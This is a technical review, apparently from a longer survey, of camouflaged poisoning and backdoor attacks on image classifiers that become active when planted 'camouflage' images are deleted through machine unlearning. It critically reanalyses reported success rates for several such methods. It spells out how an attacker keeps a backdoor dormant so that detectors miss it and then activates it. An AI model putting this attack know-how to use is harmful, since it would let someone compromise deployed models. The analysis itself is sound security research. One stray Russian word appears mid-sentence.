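| Poison | Camouflage | Poisoning | Camouflaging | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| 1% | 1% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
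| 1.5% | 1% | 5 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 2 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 6 |

The camouflage apparently has to be about as large as the poison, and making it larger didn't help. Adding more poison weakened the attack, because the poison didn't work more often and the camouflage had more to cancel. With only 0.5% poison, the targeted misclassification usually didn't occur.

The pattern makes sense, but it rests on very few runs. If two settings were equally good, a gap as wide as four successes in five against one in five would appear by chance about 20% of the time. Other runs fit the same pattern. At the stricter pixel limit of 8, the camouflage worked in three of four runs with 1% poison and in two of five with 2%. The rule of thumb is probably right, but the exact rates could easily be wrong.

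### Data augmentation

Many operators train on randomly flipped, shifted or rotated versions of their images, a practice known as data augmentation. This makes poisoning harder because the attacker's pixel changes are fitted to one exact position. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, poisoning succeeded in every run without augmentation but in only 32.5% of runs with it. Applying random flips and shifts to the poison images while optimising them raised the success rate under augmentation to 91.25%. Di and colleagues' published procedure does not include this step.

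Di and colleagues tested two kinds of augmentation on ResNet-18 with 1% poison and 1% camouflage:

| Victim's training | Poisoning | Camouflaging | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Random flips | 86% | 33% | 28% |
| Random flips and rotations up to 10 degrees | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Poisoning became less reliable and camouflaging more reliable, and the whole attack succeeded three times as often. One likely explanation is that the clean data, like the camouflage, favours the correct label. It includes thousands of ordinary deer photographs that teach the network to recognise a deer, so anything that weakens both planted sets equally leaves the target closer to that label.

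But the first row is suspicious, because the whole attack succeeded in only one run of five, compared with four of five and four of six in Di and colleagues' two other series with the same nominal setting. The runs used different seeds, and therefore different targets. Compared with those two series, flips and rotations made the attack slightly less successful. The opposing trends in the two columns may well be real, but it is uncertain whether augmentation helps the attacker overall.

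Results were similarly uneven when some of the planted images were missing. An operator who gathers images from the web may collect only some of those the attacker planted, so Di and colleagues deleted random shares of both sets before training. The whole attack succeeded in three of five runs with 5% of the planted images missing, one with 10%, four with 20%, four with 30% and one with 40%. Losing 30% of the images can't really be better for the attacker than losing 10%, so although the results suggest that the attack survives moderate losses, they don't show where it breaks down.

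### Unknown networks and several targets

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network has to design the images on a surrogate model. Di and colleagues report that the attack transfers between architectures, but they ran it three times for each pair of networks, so a pair's success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Geiping and colleagues give firmer numbers for the poison alone, from 100 trials per network with a pixel limit of 8. Poison made on a single ResNet-18 worked in 45% of trials on new ResNet-18 models, 36% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG-11. When they made the poison on six models at once, two of each type, the VGG-11 figure rose to 35%. A camouflaged attack has to transfer twice, first as camouflage and then as poison, and a surrogate may be good enough for one but not the other.

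The method extends to several targets by adding up their gradients, but a fixed number of planted images must then serve them all. With 1% poison and 1% camouflage images, Di and colleagues report success rates of 70% for poisoning and 40% for camouflaging with two targets, 36% and 33% with five, and 21% and 15% with ten. If these are rates per target, the whole attack succeeds on about 28%, 12% and 3% of targets. That is an expected 0.56 successes out of two, 0.6 out of five and 0.3 out of ten, so the attacker gains nothing by aiming at more images. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments without camouflage, by contrast, spreading 1% poison over four targets lowered the success rate for each but raised the total number of errors from 0.9 to 1.45.

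### A different way of making the poison

Di and colleagues argue that camouflage would also work with targeted attacks other than gradient matching. They tested this with Bullseye Polytope, in which the attacker alters poison images until the network represents them internally much as it represents the target. The poison worked in nine of ten runs. Camouflage made by the same method then worked in six of those nine (67%), or seven (78%) when the camouflage set was twice as large.

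This was an easier problem, though, because the victim retrained only the last layer of an already trained network, so the internal representations stayed fixed. When Geiping and colleagues tried the Bullseye objective on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, it succeeded in 3.75% of runs, compared with 90% for gradient matching. Di and colleagues have shown that a second kind of poison can be camouflaged, but only for a victim who retrains very little of the network.

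### Repeating the attack until it works

A success rate of 20% may sound reassuring. Di and colleagues argue that it shouldn't be, because the attacker can try the attack privately with different seeds and plant only a version that worked. If each try has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

The reported figures suggest that repeated tries would take little computing time. Training a network took about 45 minutes and making a planted set took about an hour and a half, so a full try, which involves making two sets and training twice, takes roughly four and a half hours. Ten tries would take about two days on one processor.

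The arithmetic is correct, but each of Di and colleagues' seeds picks a different target image, so the 20% is closer to the share of targets on which the attack worked than to the chance that one try on a given target succeeds. If every target has a 20% chance per try, at least one of ten tries succeeds 89% of the time. If half the targets have a 40% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 20%, but ten tries produce a success on only about half the targets. If the attack always works on a fifth of targets and never on the rest, ten tries are no better than one. The published results would look the same in all three cases.

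There is good evidence that attack success varies a great deal between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching without camouflage on 100 photographs of planes from CIFAR-10. They tried all nine wrong labels, with eight trials for each combination of photograph and wrong label. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the combinations succeeded in all eight trials and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40%. If every combination had the same chance of success, about 79%, only 15% would have succeeded in all eight trials and about 1% would have fallen below 40%.

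More poison doesn't remove the difference between easy and hard targets. When Xu and colleagues raised the poison from 1% to 5% of the data, the success rate on ten hard targets rose from 64% to 73%. On ten easy targets, it was 70% with 0.1% poison. They conclude that difficulty depends largely on the target. Repeating the attack would still help against a target with a 25% chance of success per try, but not against one whose chance is close to zero.

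Xu and colleagues also found that the hardest targets were images that clean models almost always classified correctly. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each test image got its correct label over the whole of training. One photograph of a car, correctly classified 99.9% of the time, gave an attack success rate of 22%. The success rate was 90% for another, correctly classified 68% of the time, and 99% for a third, correctly classified less than 3% of the time.

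The third car is the easiest target for ordinary poisoning but a bad choice for a camouflaged attack, because the model has to classify the target correctly during the dormant phase and clean models nearly always get this car wrong. The camouflage would have to correct that natural mistake as well as cancel the poison. An attacker who can choose among targets should probably prefer something like the second car, but an attacker who needs a particular photograph of a particular politician to be misclassified can't choose.

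The repeated-tries argument also requires that success in the attacker's own tests predicts success on the victim's model. Training is random, because the starting parameters, the order of the images and any augmentation differ from run to run. Geiping and colleagues warn that the same poisoned dataset may work only some of the time, so they test each one on eight newly trained networks. If every planted set works in 20% of training runs, the attacker will probably see a success by luck within ten tries, but the chance of success against the victim will still be 20%.

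An attacker can reduce this problem by retraining several times on a promising set before planting it. Each check requires two trainings, one with the camouflage and one without, which together take about an hour and a half at Di and colleagues' speeds. This is practical if the attacker can imitate the victim's data and network closely enough for the checks to be informative.

Plain repetition can therefore raise an average success rate of 20% to 89% at most. Unreliable private tests and differences between targets both lower that figure, but nobody has measured by how much for camouflaged attacks. Di and colleagues are still right that a low average rate is no protection in itself. The reduction would be simple to measure in principle, by making ten pairs of planted sets for each of a few dozen fixed targets and testing every pair on several new networks.

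### What three to ten runs can establish

Di and colleagues' attack succeeded at least once on each of the six networks, which is enough to show that it is possible. Their experiments have too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. If the targets are a random sample, the usual 95% interval for the true rate is about 1% to 72% after one success in five runs, and 28% to 99% after four in five. These ranges overlap so widely that the difference between VGG-11 and ResNet-50 could be due to chance. Seven successes in ten runs give an interval of 35% to 93%, and three in three, the best possible result in the transfer tests, is compatible with any rate above 29%.

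Pooling the networks helps only somewhat, because the 30 runs on CIFAR-10 use only five target images, and a target that is hard to misclassify can lower the success rate on all six networks. To tell a 40% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence, researchers would need around 100 runs of each, preferably with a new target every time.

### Later work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to include those larger tests or a new camouflaged attack on a single, unaltered input. Xu and colleagues studied targeted poison without camouflage, and most work on camouflage has moved to backdoors. Alam and colleagues hide triggers, as do Zhao and colleagues, and *BadFU* (2025) does the same in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker strengthens a deliberately weak backdoor by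 having clean data deleted. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) applies the plant-then-delete scheme to networks that learn from graphs, such as links between users, and the attacker does not need to see inside the victim's model.

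## Backdoors hidden by correctly labelled images that carry the trigger

A backdoor is easier to camouflage than an error on a single target, because the attacker can put the trigger in the training data under any label and doesn't need gradient matching. Images in the poison set have the trigger and the attacker's label, while those in the camouflage set have the trigger and their true labels.

Suppose the attacker wants triggered images classified as "airplane", and the poison set has 100 triggered images of other things, all labelled "airplane". A network that answers "airplane" whenever it sees the trigger matches all 100 labels, while one that goes by the rest of the image matches none. The attacker then adds 500 camouflage images, which carry the trigger but have their true labels, 50 from each of ten classes. Now the trigger rule matches only 150 of the 600 labels (the 100 poison images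 and the 50 real airplanes), and going by the rest of the image matches 500, so training favours ignoring the trigger. If the victim deletes the camouflage images and retrains, the trigger rule again matches the label of every triggered image.

The other clean images barely affect this count because none of them carries the trigger. They teach the network to recognise a frog, but not how to label a frog with a checkerboard in the corner. So a small poison set can create a backdoor in a mostly clean dataset, and a fairly small camouflage set can suppress it.

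In this example, images with the trigger are still more likely than ordinary ones to be labelled "airplane" (a quarter of them are, compared with a tenth of ordinary images). An experiment is needed to find out whether the network uses this correlation.

### Older uses of correctly labelled trigger images

Backdoor attacks used correctly labelled images that carry the trigger before anyone used them with machine unlearning. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) calls them cover images and describes an attack in which the trigger works only on inputs from one class. The tests used GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Without cover images, attack images taken from a single class made the network misclassify roughly 60% of triggered signs across all classes. With 2% attack images and 0.1% cover images (about 40), the network misclassified 12.1% of triggered signs from outside the chosen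 class and still gave the attacker's label to 97.0% of those from the chosen class. With 1% cover images, the two rates were 4.7% and 98.0%.

The network had learned a conditional rule: respond to the trigger only on signs of one class. A camouflaged backdoor has to stay dormant on every input, so the attacker must ensure that no other feature separates the poison from the camouflage. Otherwise, the network may learn a conditional rule here too.

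Defenders also use correctly labelled images that carry the trigger to repair networks. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a suspected trigger from a trained network. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), it then adds the reconstructed trigger to 20% of a set of clean images, labels them correctly and trains the network further on the set. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) explains that this works because training on triggered images from different classes with their true labels stops the network from treating the trigger as a feature of the target class.

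In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) leave the network's parameters fixed and train a small add-on, called an adapter, on correctly labelled images that carry the trigger. When they had identified the attacker's label correctly, this repair cut the average ASR of small patch triggers from 99% to 7.2% on GTSRB, but only from 100% to 46.1% on CIFAR-100. They use ordinary clean images instead when they can't reconstruct a compact trigger, so some of the repairs in these averages may not have used triggered images. Because the original parameters don't change, detaching the adapter would bring the backdoor back.

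Camouflage works much like a repair to the backdoored model, but the attacker supplies the correctly labelled images in advance and can later have them deleted. The attacker also has the advantage of using the actual trigger, while the defender must work with a reconstruction of it.

### BAU

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, used this principle in an early unlearning attack called BAU. Neither of its two versions requires access to the victim's network or to the rest of the network's training data. They tested BAU on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), running each experiment five times.

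The first version, which they call input-targeted, has no trigger pattern. The attacker makes slightly noisy copies of one image, then plants 5 with a false label as poison and 15 (10 on CIFAR-10) with the true label as camouflage. Zhang and colleagues measured success on the original image and 50 new noisy copies. The success rate was 0% on all four datasets before deletion and 100% after the victim deleted the camouflage and retrained. These are averages over five runs per dataset, so the attack must have worked perfectly in all 20 runs. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most 0.34 percentage points.

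This version is targeted poisoning, and it is far more reliable than gradient matching. But Di and colleagues tackled a harder problem, using correct labels throughout and no copies of the target. In BAU, the poison and the camouflage are the same picture under two labels, and the network in effect learns whichever label has more copies. Before deletion there are 15 camouflage copies and 5 poison copies, and afterwards only the 5 poison copies remain. As with flipped copies, a search for duplicates would find them.

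The second version is a backdoor whose trigger is a white four-by-four-pixel square in the bottom right corner, dimmed to a fraction $\alpha$ of full brightness. The attacker adds the trigger to randomly chosen images, then labels the poison images with the attacker's label and the camouflage images with their true labels.

| Dataset | Poison images | Camouflage images | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion |
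|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 150 | 4.84% | 93.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 100 | 1.90% | 88.95% |
| GTSRB | 300 | 600 | 5.09% | 78.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 100 | 0.45% | 77.66% |

The last column is for deletion of the whole camouflage set. If the attacker deletes the set in batches, the ASR rises slowly at first. The attack needs more planted images if the model is trained on separate shards.

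### Why the camouflage trigger is brighter

Zhang and colleagues' design uses a larger $\alpha$ in the camouflage than in the poison, on the grounds that a trigger with more influence on the network suppresses the backdoor better. A simplified network shows why. Suppose the trigger adds $w\alpha$ to the score of the attacker's label, where $w$ is a weight that training adjusts. With cross-entropy loss, the slope of one image's loss with respect to $w$ is

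$$\alpha \, (p - t),$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the attacker's label, and $t$ is 1 for a poison image and 0 for a camouflage image of another class. Poison images push $w$ up and camouflage images push it down, each in proportion to its own $\alpha$. If the camouflage square is twice as bright, each camouflage image has twice the leverage on $w$.

Using a brighter square in the camouflage images also gives the attacker a safety margin. To classify those images correctly, the network has to keep $w\alpha$ too small to overturn the true label at full camouflage brightness. The attacker later puts the square on real inputs at half that brightness, so it has only half the effect. This assumes that the trigger's effect grows with brightness, as it does in the simplified network. A deep network could instead learn to associate a grey square with the attacker's label and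 ignore a white one, and then the camouflage would fail.

It is unclear whether the results in the table used a brighter camouflage trigger. For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues list one $\alpha$ per dataset, 0.5 for greyscale images and 0.7 for colour, and write that the camouflage images receive the trigger "in the same way" as the poison. They also do not report comparing equal and unequal brightness, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

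The CIFAR-10 result is puzzling. With 300 poison images and 100 camouflage images, the trigger rule is right on at least three quarters of the triggered training images, which suggests the backdoor should be active. Yet the measured ASR was 0.45%, the lowest of the four. The camouflage trigger may have been brighter, or the poison may have been only just strong enough to create a backdoor, so that a small opposing effect from the camouflage images could stop it. The второй explanation would fit the modest 77.66% after deletion. The cover images in *Demon in the Variant* were also effective in small numbers, but there the network could learn an easy conditional rule based on class. BAU's poison comes from randomly chosen images, so no such rule is available.

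### ReVeil

Alam and colleagues make their camouflage by adding the trigger $\Delta$ to an image $x_i$, adding a little random noise, and keeping the true label $y_i$. A camouflage example is the pair

$$(x_i + \Delta + \eta_i, \; y_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta_i$ is Gaussian and independent for every pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. To make this camouflage, the attacker only needs to be able to add a trigger to a picture. They don't optimise anything, so they don't need to query the victim's network, train a surrogate or collect extra data for one.

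They tested ReVeil with four triggers: the BadNets checkerboard; BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in the image; WaNet, which warps the image slightly; and FTrojan, which alters the image's frequency components. The amount of poison ranged from 1% of the clean data for BadNets to 10% for WaNet, with five camouflage images for every poison image. They used a different network for each dataset. Each result is an average of five runs, and the table also averages over the four triggers.

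| Dataset | Network | ASR without camouflage | ASR with camouflage | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 99.06% | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| GTSRB | MobileNetV2 | 97.56% | 6.62% | 96.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNetB0 | 95.65% | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-50 | 95.96% | 11.57% | 95.23% |

Benign accuracy was on average 1.29% lower with camouflage than with poison alone, and 1.38% lower after deletion.

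The middle ASR column is the most informative. Alam and colleagues deleted the camouflage with an exact method, which they describe as the naive version of SISA. If that means retraining on all the remaining data, the network after deletion was trained on the same clean and poison images as the network that never had camouflage. The first and last columns should then agree apart from random variation, and they nearly do. However, WaNet's benign accuracy was about 3.5% lower after deletion than with poison alone. Retraining on the same data would not explain that gap, so something else may have differed.

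Camouflage suppresses the backdoor strongly but not completely. An unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network with 83% accuracy, like the ones here, would label about 2% of other images "airplane" if its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes. The camouflaged networks gave that label to nearly 18% of triggered images on average. Results also varied widely between triggers. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR with camouflage was 1.40% for FTrojan and 18.68% for BadNets. Alam and colleagues judge the suppression sufficient because the three backdoor detectors they tried no longer flagged the networks, which is a different standard from behaving like a clean network.

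### How many camouflage images for each poison image

Alam and colleagues varied the ratio of camouflage to poison images. On CIFAR-10 the ASR fell as follows:

| Trigger | One camouflage image per poison image | Five per poison image |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 63.40% | 17.70% |
| BppAttack | 51.80% | 17.29% |
| WaNet | 53.31% | 18.70% |
| FTrojan | 51.97% | 17.90% |

At a ratio of 1, a triggered frog in the training data is as likely to be labelled "airplane" as "frog", so an ASR near 50% is unsurprising. With more camouflage, "frog" becomes the more likely label. A network that always output the more likely label would have an ASR close to zero at any ratio well above 1, but these networks still gave the attacker's label to more than one in six triggered images at a ratio of 5.

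One explanation is that the networks partly memorise individual images. If a network copied the label of the most similar triggered image in its training data, it would output the attacker's label for about half of triggered inputs at a ratio of 1 and for one in six (16.7%) at a ratio of 5. The CIFAR-10 figures are very close to these rates. The other three datasets have lower average rates at a ratio of 5, between 6.62% and 11.57%, so copying can't be the whole explanation, and the match on CIFAR-10 may be a coincidence.

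Camouflage requires the attacker to plant more data. With five camouflage images for each poison image, the planted data is six times as large as the poison set alone.

### How much noise

ReVeil suppressed the backdoor best with an intermediate amount of noise. For the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, at a ratio of 5, the results were:

| Noise $\sigma$ | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
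| ASR with camouflage | 20.55% | 18.18% | 17.70% | 18.20% | 33.61% |

Alam and colleagues explain that weak noise has too little influence on the network, while strong noise makes it overfit to irrelevant details. The second claim is plausible and can be made more specific. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, $\sigma = 0.1$ is about 25 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which is visible as grain. Only the camouflage images have this grain, not the poison images, so the network can learn to ignore the trigger on grainy images and respond to it on clear ones, much as the networks in *Demon in the Variant* responded to the trigger only on one class of sign. The attacker's real inputs are clear, so the backdoor is partly active before any deletion.

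The explanation for weak noise is less convincing. Even at the lowest noise level, the camouflage cut the ASR from 100% to 20.55%, so the correct labels on triggered images must account for nearly all of the drop. More noise lowered the ASR by less than three further percentage points, and without a reported spread over the five runs it is hard to know how much of this is chance. More noise could still have a small real effect if slight variation makes the camouflage images harder to memorise one by one, but Alam and colleagues did not test this.

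ReVeil's preferred noise setting of 0.001 is also tiny, about a quarter of one step on the same scale. If the attacker saved the images in an ordinary format with 256 levels per colour, rounding would remove most of the noise and leave about one pixel value in twenty changed by a single step. ReVeil would probably work about as well with no noise. It would then be BAU's trigger version with equal trigger strength and more camouflage. A test at $\sigma = 0$ would settle this, but the lowest published noise level is 0.00001.

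### What the attention maps show

To explain the suppression, Alam and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most influence a network's score for a class. In their heat maps for five triggered CIFAR-10 images, the heat concentrates on the checkerboard when the network was trained with poison alone, and is more spread out when the training data also included noisy, correctly labelled trigger images. They conclude that the conflicting labels reduce the network's reliance on the trigger without eliminating it.

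The maps are consistent with this conclusion but don't show a cause. Each one combines the heat map for the predicted class with the one for the attacker's class. When a network starts classifying a triggered image of a frog correctly, the map for the predicted class will cover more of the frog. The spread-out heat could therefore just reflect the lower ASR. The second network also had only as many noisy images as poison images, a ratio at which the BadNets trigger still had an ASR of 63.40% in the main tests. If the noise was similar, the maps come from a network whose backdoor still worked on most triggered images.

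*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested several kinds of explanation method, including the family Grad-CAM belongs to, on networks trained to rely on misleading signals. The methods could reveal reliance on a visible signal if the user already knew what to look for, but none helped participants detect a signal they didn't know about. This doesn't undermine Alam and colleagues' reading of the maps, because they knew where their checkerboard was. An operator without that knowledge could not expect to find a backdoor the same way.

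Researchers could get better evidence by adding the trigger to many clean images and measuring how much the score for the attacker's label rises in a clean network, a poisoned one and a camouflaged one. If the link between the trigger and that label is suppressed but still present, the score should rise in the camouflaged network even on images the network still classifies correctly.

Whether the link survives inside the dormant network matters when the victim uses approximate unlearning, which starts from that network's parameters. With exact unlearning, the victim discards the network and retrains from scratch. The new network learns the backdoor from the poison images still in the training data, whether or not the link survived in the old one.

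### The poison still has false labels

In both BAU and ReVeil, only the camouflage images are correctly labelled. The poison images include frogs and ships labelled "airplane", which a person looking at them would notice. Zhao and colleagues therefore count both attacks as dirty-label. With the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, ReVeil uses about 500 of these mislabelled poison images and 2,500 camouflage images.

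Removing falsely labelled images before training therefore disrupts this attack more than attacks that use flipped copies, where the poison stays in the training data. It removes the poison from this attack, and the only trigger images left are correctly labelled ones, which teach the network to ignore the trigger. The attacker could then delete this camouflage without activating a backdoor.

An attacker who expects such a check needs correctly labelled poison too, and the simple camouflage may not work well enough with it. Zhao and colleagues added noise camouflage similar to ReVeil's to Sleeper Agent, whose poison is clean-label. For each poison image, they used three triggered images with uniform random noise and true labels. This camouflage failed to keep the backdoor inactive before deletion.

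## Backdoors hidden by optimised camouflage, with and without false labels

ReVeil's simple camouflage leaves the backdoor partly active before deletion and requires five camouflage images for every poison image, and the poison images have false labels. Other attacks try to improve on this by optimising the planted images. Unlike ReVeil, they require the attacker to have a surrogate model and some data resembling the victim's.

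### Influence functions

Like ReVeil, *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) starts with triggered images that have their true labels. It then alters the pixels slightly to strengthen the camouflage. It does not change the poison, so an attacker can combine the camouflage with an existing backdoor. It chooses the pixel changes using influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a small change to one training example would affect the trained model's loss on another input.

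Let $z$ be a camouflage example, $z'$ a poison example and $\delta$ a small change to the pixels of $z$. With $N$ training examples, the estimate is

$$\text{change in } \ell(z') \approx -\frac{1}{N} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z) \, \delta.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z) \, \delta$ is the change in the camouflage example's gradient caused by the pixel change. Multiplying by $-H^{-1}/N$ gives the resulting shift in the trained parameters. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves, and the parameters shift further in directions where the loss is flatter. Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta \ell(z')$ then gives the change in the loss on the poison example.

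For example, in a model with one parameter and a curvature of 0.5, a pixel change that raises the slope of the camouflage example's loss by 0.2 lowers the trained parameter by $0.4/N$. If the poison example's loss has a slope of −3, that loss rises by $1.2/N$. One image has a tiny effect, but the attacker can plant hundreds.

The attacker wants the loss on the poison to be high, because the poison has the attacker's label and a high loss means the model isn't predicting that label. If the loss curved equally in all directions, $H$ would only rescale the result, and the best pixel changes would make the camouflage gradient point in the opposite direction to the poison gradient. The method is therefore close to gradient matching, with a correction for curvature.

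The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is smooth and convex, which isn't true of deep networks. Huang and colleagues accept this and use only the sign of the estimated influence to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value. They repeat this 40 times, changing each value by at most 2 in total on the 0 to 255 scale. Changes of 1 or 2 survive being saved in an ordinary image format, unlike most of ReVeil's noise.

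Their surrogate is a publicly available ConvNeXt network pretrained on ImageNet. They retrain only its last layers, using a set of images equal to 10% of the victim's training data. In each of eight rounds, they change the pixels, retrain those layers on the new camouflage and recompute the influences.

### What the optimisation adds in UBA-Inf

Huang and colleagues compared UBA-Inf with their own implementation of BAU, the simpler attack by Zhang and colleagues. Both attacks used the BadNets trigger and the same share of planted images, and the victim deleted the camouflage by fully retraining the model.

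| Dataset | ASR before deletion, BAU | ASR before deletion, UBA-Inf | ASR after deletion, UBA-Inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.71% | 21.94% | 100.00% |
| MNIST | 90.14% | 29.42% | 100.00% |
| GTSRB | 28.44% | 22.15% | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 37.95% | 16.57% | 92.26% |

Optimising the camouflage lowered the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) before deletion on all four datasets, though by only about six points on GTSRB (the paper claims at least ten on every dataset). On CIFAR-10, the ASR is 100% with the poison alone, about 37% with plain camouflage and 22% with optimised camouflage. The influence functions therefore account for less than a fifth of the total reduction, and the rest comes from putting true labels on triggered images. After deletion, the attacks with plain and optimised camouflage were about equally strong, as expected, because retraining discards the camouflage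 in both cases.

The MNIST comparison may be unfair to BAU. Zhang and colleagues reported an ASR of 4.84% before deletion on that dataset, with three camouflage images per poison image. Huang and colleagues got 90.14% with 2.5 per poison image. Such a small difference in the ratio is unlikely to explain the gap in ASR, so Huang and colleagues' version of BAU probably lacks something the original had, perhaps the brighter trigger in the camouflage images.

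They also varied the numbers of planted images on CIFAR-10. Some of the resulting ASRs before deletion were:

| Poison images | 200 camouflage images | 600 camouflage images | 1,000 camouflage images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.07% | 4.00% | 2.34% |
| 600 | 21.94% | 11.51% | 6.87% |
| 1,000 | 31.14% | 14.27% | 10.74% |

The CIFAR-10 result in the first table matches the entry for 600 poison and 200 camouflage images, although the paper's text gives 400 poison images. An attacker can therefore activate this backdoor by deleting the 200 camouflage images, whereas ReVeil's whole camouflage set has about 2,500.

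That difference is weaker evidence about the effect of optimisation than it seems. ReVeil's BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 63.40% with equal numbers of poison and camouflage images, while in Huang and colleagues' tests even the unoptimised BAU had an ASR of only 36.71% with a third as many camouflage images as poison images. Some other difference between the experiments, such as the networks, the training or the exact trigger, must matter more than optimisation. UBA-Inf also doesn't set a record for the fewest deletions, since BAU's original CIFAR-10 attack needed only 100.

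The choice of surrogate seems to matter little. Across three surrogates and three victim networks, the ASR before deletion ranged from 16.45% to 28.30%, and the downloaded ConvNeXt did about as well as surrogates with the victim's architecture.

### UBA-Inf with correct labels

UBA-Inf's camouflage always has true labels, but the poison has them only if the hidden backdoor is clean-label. Two of the four backdoors that Huang and colleagues tried, LC and Sig, are clean-label. LC adds a small patch and changes pixels to make the image itself harder to recognise, while Sig adds faint stripes. On CIFAR-10 with full retraining, the ASR rose from 21.57% to 91.81% for LC and from 8.61% to 89.59% for Sig.

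So attaching optimised camouflage to an existing attack can hide a backdoor without any false labels. But LC needed 3,000 poisoned images, or 6% of the training data. Clean-label poison has to come from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs, and each CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images, so the attacker would have to control 60% of that class. Sig needed 600 images, or 12% of the class. LC also failed on GTSRB, where the ASR after deletion was only 5.15%, and mostly failed on Tiny-ImageNet (28.11%). Huang and colleagues recommend using a different backdoor in such cases.

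### Reviving a backdoor that is fading

Some services keep training their models on new data, which gradually weakens a backdoor. Huang and colleagues simulated this by planting 400 poison images over 40 passes of training and then continuing with clean data only. The ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell below 50% within about 20 further passes. In another test, they also planted 200 camouflage images and had them deleted once the ASR had fallen to about 50%. The ASR then jumped, mostly stayed between 70% and 80%, and took about 80 passes to drop below 50% again. They describe this as a fourfold improvement in persistence.

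However, the deletion request in this experiment strengthened a backdoor that was already active. Its ASR was well above 50% before it began to fade, so an operator testing for the trigger would have found it. The comparison also lets only one of the two attackers act a second time. A service that keeps accepting new data would presumably accept another batch of poison too, but Huang and colleagues didn't compare the deletion request with a second batch.

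### Why correct labels make dormancy harder

When triggered frogs are labelled "airplane", a network can match the labels only by using the trigger. Clean-label poison instead consists of real airplanes with the trigger added, which the network can recognise without using the trigger. The camouflage then adds triggered frogs labelled "frog". Every planted image now has a label that matches its content, so it is not obvious why the network would learn the trigger at all.

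The attacker therefore needs a trigger that the network will learn anyway, as an extra clue that an image is an airplane. The camouflage has to keep the network from acting on this clue without erasing it. UBA-Inf makes the poison and camouflage sets separately, so whether they work together depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues design the two sets together.

### Two networks trained against a simulated deletion

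Zhao and colleagues train one network to generate triggers and another to generate camouflage. The trigger generator makes a faint pattern specific to each image, so there is no fixed patch for an inspector to find. They keep only the smooth variations in the pattern, which are harder to see than fine detail. An image $x$ with its trigger added is written $B(x)$. To make a camouflage image, they add the trigger to an image from another class, then add a second faint pattern from the camouflage generator. Every image keeps its original label.

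The attacker trains both generators on a surrogate by repeating a cycle:

1. Make poison and camouflage images with the current generators.
2. Train the surrogate on clean data and both planted sets, which gives parameters $\theta_{cpc}$.
3. Apply an unlearning method to some of the camouflage, which gives parameters $\theta_u$.
4. Adjust both generators according to how these two models behave.

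This is a bilevel problem like the one in targeted poisoning. Zhao and colleagues avoid backpropagating through training by treating the two models as fixed whenever they adjust the generators.

The trigger generator has two main aims. Before deletion, triggered images should get their true label $y$, and after deletion they should get the attacker's label. The second aim is the activation loss,

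$$L_{act} = \text{average of } \ell(B(x), \, y_{adversarial}; \, \theta_u),$$

and the first is the same expression with $y$ and $\theta_{cpc}$ in place of $y_{adversarial}$ and $\theta_u$. A further term keeps the trigger faint, and another requires a clean model to classify triggered images correctly. Without this last requirement, the generator might learn patterns that fool any network, poisoned or not, and there would be no need for planted data. The requirement seems to work, since an unpoisoned network gave the attacker's label to only 3.93% of triggered images.

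### How the camouflage generator works

The camouflage generator also has two main losses. The gradient-opposing loss compares two gradients at $\theta_{cpc}$. One, $g_{tr}$, comes from a triggered frog with the label "airplane" and stands for what the backdoor would teach the network. The other, $g_{ca}$, comes from the finished camouflage image of the same frog, labelled "frog". The loss is

$$L_{opp} = 1 + \frac{\langle g_{ca}, \, g_{tr} \rangle}{\lVert g_{ca} \rVert \, \lVert g_{tr} \rVert},$$

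which is 0 when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Di and colleagues' camouflage loss has a minus sign in the same place, because they match the gradient of the right answer, while Zhao and colleagues oppose the gradient of the wrong one.

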